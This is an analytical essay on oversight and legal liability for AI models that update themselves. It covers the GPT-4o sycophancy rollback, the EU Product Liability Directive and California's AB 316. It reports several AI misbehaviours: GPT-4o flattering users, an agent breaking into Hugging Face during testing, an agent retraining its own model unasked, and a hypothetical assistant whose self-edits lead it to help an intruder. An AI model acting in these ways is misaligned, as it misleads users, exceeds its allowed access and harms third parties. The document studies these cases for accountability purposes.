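| Decision | Whether to release one of 40 updates | Whether to release their combined result and let the process continue |
| Time for review | 18 minutes per update | 12 reviewer-hours for the batch |
| Main evidence | The self-edit and its test results | Tests of the combined version, and a close study of eight updates |
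| Likely failure | Approval without understanding | A rare fault that neither the tests nor the sample reveals |
| Question after harm | Why did you approve this update? | Why did you think this process was safe enough to continue? |

If the reviewers choose the eight updates at random and one of the 40 is harmful, they have a 20% chance of studying it. If five are harmful, they have a 69% chance of studying at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults but not rare ones, and it works only if the reviewers recognize a harmful update when they see one.

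The owner needs to know what the process is allowed to change, what the tests leave out, what the reviewers found and how they chose their sample, but doesn't need to know every self-edit. The owner must also compare the current version with the last one the company examined thoroughly, and know how to stop the process and which version to restore.

A batch owner's job resembles what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls systemic oversight, which follows a system's behavior over days or weeks instead of checking single outputs. It warns that organizations can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. If the batch owner needs a sales director's permission to stop the updates, the director should share responsibility for the batch.

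A company could combine the two approaches by requiring individual approval only for risky updates. Some practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues studied recommend this for code, where a change to the login system is plainly riskier than a change to a button's color. The risk of a self-edit is harder to judge by reading it, so the company would have to rely partly on how much each edit changed the model's behavior. Someone would also have to be accountable for the rule used to sort the updates.

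### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This is the best-documented update that a company has had to reverse, though OpenAI's staff made it, not the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

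The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version generally did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems.

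OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account and does not name the person who made the decision. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI is accountable, but not who weighed the testers' concerns against the scores.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but press reports suggest that the warning was more specific. A New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. According to The Decoder, the team found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. A dated entry in the testers' own words would settle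 the disagreement, but neither OpenAI's accounts nor the press reports include one.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly. The release reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could restore it because it had kept that version and knew which update to undo.

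Finding the cause was harder. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier that week, said that focusing too much on short-term feedback had made the model overly supportive. In the longer account, OpenAI was less certain. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. To separate the effects of feedback, memory and newer data, engineers would have to train eight versions, one for each combination, and repeat each with different random seeds, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

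The public record contained much less detail. In its April 25 release notes, quoted by BGR, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" and said that the model was now better at guiding conversations. OpenAI later admitted that the notes did not contain enough information. Someone who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice could not have learned from the notes that its answers had become less trustworthy.

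The speed of updates doesn't explain the failure either. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, and its testers had time to form an opinion. OpenAI gave their opinion too little weight because it did not then treat personality problems as grounds to block a launch. The people who noticed the problem may not have been the ones who decided on the release, in which case they lacked the authority to stop it even though they were not overloaded. A better log could have preserved the warning, but someone would still have had to act on it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over such concerns even when the scores looked good.

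A similar fault would be much harder to undo in a model that updates itself 40 times a day. Between Thursday and Monday, the model would have made about 160 more updates. Restoring Thursday's version would discard all of them, including the useful ones. To find out which were safe to keep, the company's two reviewers would need 20 working days at 90 minutes per update.

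## How the law assigns responsibility for behavior after release

A court may order the company to pay for the harm even if nobody at the company understood the update that led its assistant to help the intruder. A court is also a forum in Bovens's sense and can impose consequences.

What a victim must prove depends on the type of claim. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three types. In a fault-based claim, the victim must show that the defendant caused the harm intentionally or carelessly. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the harm resulted from a risk for which the defendant is legally responsible. In a product liability claim, the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. None of these claims requires explaining how the model's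 weights produced the behavior. An update record can be evidence of what the approver knew, which matters for fault, or of when a defect appeared, which matters for product liability.

### Defects that appear after release

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a law from 1985. It covers only products that businesses first supply or use in the EU after December 8, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after release.

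The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), read here in the text before official publication, come close to answering Matthias. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but do not bind courts by themselves. Under one of them, manufacturers of a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable if it causes harm. Because the manufacturer chose to sell something unpredictable, its unpredictability does not excuse the manufacturer. Calderonio reasons similarly about the person who starts an adaptive factory, although the directive imposes a duty to pay without assigning blame.

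Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software, including an update, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorizes the update, or if it can still supply updates. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers would almost certainly have this control, even if the model wrote the update.

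The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product was not enough to reveal the defect, regardless of what its own staff knew. This defense looks weak because, although the forty conversations about network repairs might have looked harmless to any expert, someone could have tried break-in requests on the updated copy before release. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, Finland will continue to exclude the defense, while Germany keeps it for most products.

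Only people, not organizations, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The hospital would therefore need another legal basis, such as its contract, to recover the cost of repairing its computers. A leak of medical records would not by itself entitle patients to compensation under the directive either. But a patient could claim for an injury caused when the break-in shut down the drug-dispensing system. The intruder's role would not reduce what the company owed. The patient would still have to convince the court that the assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the company would reply that no software can resist every determined criminal.

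### When learning creates a new product

Some changes are so large that the law treats the result as a new product. The directive calls such a change a substantial modification. Product safety rules may define the threshold, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems that keep learning, by exempting changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. Where no such threshold exists, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

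- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It makes the product riskier, or hazardous in a new or different way.

A recital applies this idea to AI systems that learn continuously. The modified system counts as made available when the modification is "actually made". Victims normally lose the right to compensation ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

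Under the first condition, if the company's initial risk assessment predicted that learning might weaken the assistant's refusals, a later loss of refusals would not be a substantial modification. Oddly, the company would avoid a new ten-year period because it had foreseen the danger. It could still be liable for the defect, and its prediction could be used as evidence against it.

Gradual change is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant goes through 40 updates a day, each lowering its refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. After ten days the rate has fallen by 40 points, but no single update made much difference. The directive does not specify when small modifications add up to a substantial one. A record that compares each version with the released one would help a court choose the date when the change became substantial, but the court would still need to decide how much change counts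 as substantial.

### A case that depends on a date

Suppose the company released its assistant on October 1, 2026, in a country that has adopted the directive. In January 2027 the intruder breaks into the hospital, and a patient is injured. Investigators give the intruder's requests to each saved version 100 times.

| Version | Went live | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | October 1 | 97 |
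| Update 211 | December 4 | 96 |
| Update 212 | December 10 | 31 |

The 1985 law also lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect arose after release, and it has no exception for software updates. These results could let the company escape liability this way, because the original version almost always refused, so the defect probably did not exist on October 1.

Under the new directive, the same results would help the patient because the company controlled the update. Which law applies depends on whether update 212 created a new product. The court could find that it did, because the initial risk assessment had not foreseen a loss of refusals and the risk of break-ins had risen. The new product would then date from December 10, after the cutoff, and the company would lose its defense. If update 212 had gone live on December 7, the old law would have applied and the company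 would probably have won.

The new rules seem to cover a product released before them if it is later substantially modified, because the modified product is treated as new. The directive does not state this, and no court has tested the interpretation.

The record also has to contain the right date. If training ended on December 7 and the new version went live on December 10, the company would argue that it had "actually made" the modification on December 7. The patient has the better argument, since nobody could use the modified product before December 10, but a record with only one of the two dates could not settle the matter. An employee could also change December 10 to December 7 without breaking Nagaraj's hash chain, which does not cover the time of an update. An outside validator who had noted when each fingerprint arrived might be able to expose the change.

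The patient may need the record to show that the new law applies, but the directive's duty to disclose evidence is part of that law. Until the court decides which law governs the case, the patient may have to obtain the record under ordinary national procedure.

### Disclosure and presumed defects

Once the directive applies, a patient can get access to the record and may not have to prove everything the record leaves unclear.

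1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the patient's request, the court requires the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, can protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present the material in an understandable form.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
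4. If the company discloses it but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The fourth step is particularly important for self-modifying models. Before the directive existed, Fernández Llorca and colleagues used case studies of cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education to examine how a victim might prove a claim. They argued that an expert could struggle to prove fault or a defect even if the defendant handed over documentation, training data and logs. One reason they gave was that some systems keep learning.

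The directive relaxes the standard of proof. According to a European Union recital, a person with a claim about an AI system does not have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. Update opacity therefore does not defeat the claim. In the example, the fall from 96 refusals to 31 would be good evidence that a defect was likely, even if nobody could say how the forty conversations caused it.

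Notices to users, such as a message that update 212 "may respond differently to security requests", would not protect the company much either. Another recital states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

### National laws as of December 2026

The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must adopt by December 9, 2026. A few months before the deadline, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

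At least two more countries have since finished. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and southeastern Europe, lists Slovakia among the countries with a new law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the rules take effect on December 9. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not finished. At least five countries have finished in total, and the number may be higher because others may have adopted laws during the autumn.

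Directives bind member states, but generally do not let one private party sue another directly. If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient there may have to rely on the older national law, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament adopted it late. So the date in an update record could have different legal consequences in two neighboring countries.

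### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has a narrower law, AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, which is broad enough to include models that update themselves.

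The company therefore could not defend itself in California by arguing that its assistant had rewritten its own weights and so nobody was responsible for the result. It could still argue that the assistant did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation, so the patient would still need a basis for the claim. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) describes one possible basis, the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

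A company could therefore use Matthias's argument to dispute foreseeability, and an update record could support or defeat that claim. Foreseeability matters less under the EU directive, where the company would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

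California's case against OpenAI may show how courts assess foreseeability. The state sued in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The suit concerns agents in testing, not models that update themselves, so it may not settle how courts should treat a model's edits to itself.

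### From developer to user

The company that sells the assistant may have built it on another company's model, and the hospital may have customized the assistant further. The table shows how responsibility could pass along that chain.

| Party | EU directive | Defense barred by AB 316 | Useful entries in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Liable if its model was defective, as a product or as a component | Yes, as developer | The version it supplied, and any later updates it made |
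| Company that fine-tunes the model | Liable as a manufacturer if it sells the result under its own name or substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control | Yes, as modifier | The versions before and after fine-tuning |
| Hospital that deploys it | Usually not liable, unless it becomes a manufacturer, but national negligence law may apply | Yes, as user | The version in use, and any notices received |
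| Individual user | Not liable as a mere user, but an injured user's own negligence may reduce compensation | Yes, as user | What the user approved or ignored |

If several companies are liable, the patient can demand full compensation from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. A good record may be most valuable for deciding each company's share. A company that modified a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This rule suits a car with new brakes better than a model, because ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight. A more practical test would be to give the intruder's requests to the version from before fine-tuning. If that version also helps the intruder, the fine-tuning probably did not introduce the defect.

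It is unclear how these categories apply when an agent retrains its own model without being instructed to, as one did in Irregular's experiment. Suppose the hospital had downloaded an open-weights model and its maintenance agent did the same. The directive places liability on a "natural or legal person" who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service, and an agent is neither. The hospital is the obvious candidate because it gave the agent its access and used the result, but a court would have to decide whether giving access amounts to making the modification. The directive might not cover the original developer if it had released the model as free, open-source software without any commercial purpose.

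Contracts can move the risk again. Farrag and Saber found that Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. Yet Cursor also documents a product that performs the evaluation itself and records it as an approval. A user may therefore bear the risk of an approval that no person made. Farrag and Saber connect such arrangements with the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs responsibility for a system they could barely control.

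Similar terms for a self-updating assistant could require the hospital to check every new version, even if it could not refuse any. They might also prevent the hospital from recovering its own losses. But they would not bind the patient, who never agreed to them, and the directive bars a company from limiting by contract what it owes an injured person.

### Compensation and control

Those who tie accountability to control can object that compensation comes too late. Paying the patient does not mean that anyone could have refused update 212, and a company with good insurance might carry on as before. The reply is that the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to give someone the power to refuse updates.

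Suppose an approval gate costs €2 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 1%. If a break-in would cause €80 million of harm, the gate prevents an expected €3.2 million of harm a year. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would save money by installing the gate. If it expected victims to recover only half, the gate would save it €1.6 million a year, less than the gate costs. Rules on disclosure and presumed defects can affect how carefully a company controls its updates because they change how much it expects to pay.

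The reply has limits. Under the directive, the company would not have to pay for the hospital's own losses, and no company can pay more than it has. A company can also be liable without knowing which precautions work. It might hire more people to read training data, although experts often fail to predict the data's effects by reading it. Liability can motivate control, but someone still has to design a gate that catches harmful updates.

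### When records expose the people who keep them

An honest record can also help a person suing the company. If a tester at the company had written that update 212 "refuses less often", that entry could become the patient's best evidence. Reed Smith warns that the directive's disclosure rules may greatly expand access to companies' files, and that communications with in-house lawyers are not confidential in many member states. Employees may write fewer comments if they know that a court may read them.

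The presumption of a defect does not fully correct this incentive. It applies when a company fails to disclose evidence that it has, so a company that never recorded the tester's concern may have nothing to withhold. A legal duty to keep records partly solves this problem. According to a European Union recital, courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. The AI Act requires such logging for high-risk systems, but the EU postponed those rules in July 2026.

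Keeping few records is risky for the company too. If the patient shows that a defect was likely, the company needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and without saved versions it could not prove that the fault came from the original developer's model. Wolf Theiss advises businesses to consider keeping detailed records for this reason. This is sound advice for a company that tests its updates and acts on warnings, but a company that ignores warnings risks more by keeping complete records than by keeping few. Companies should therefore not have sole control over what they log.
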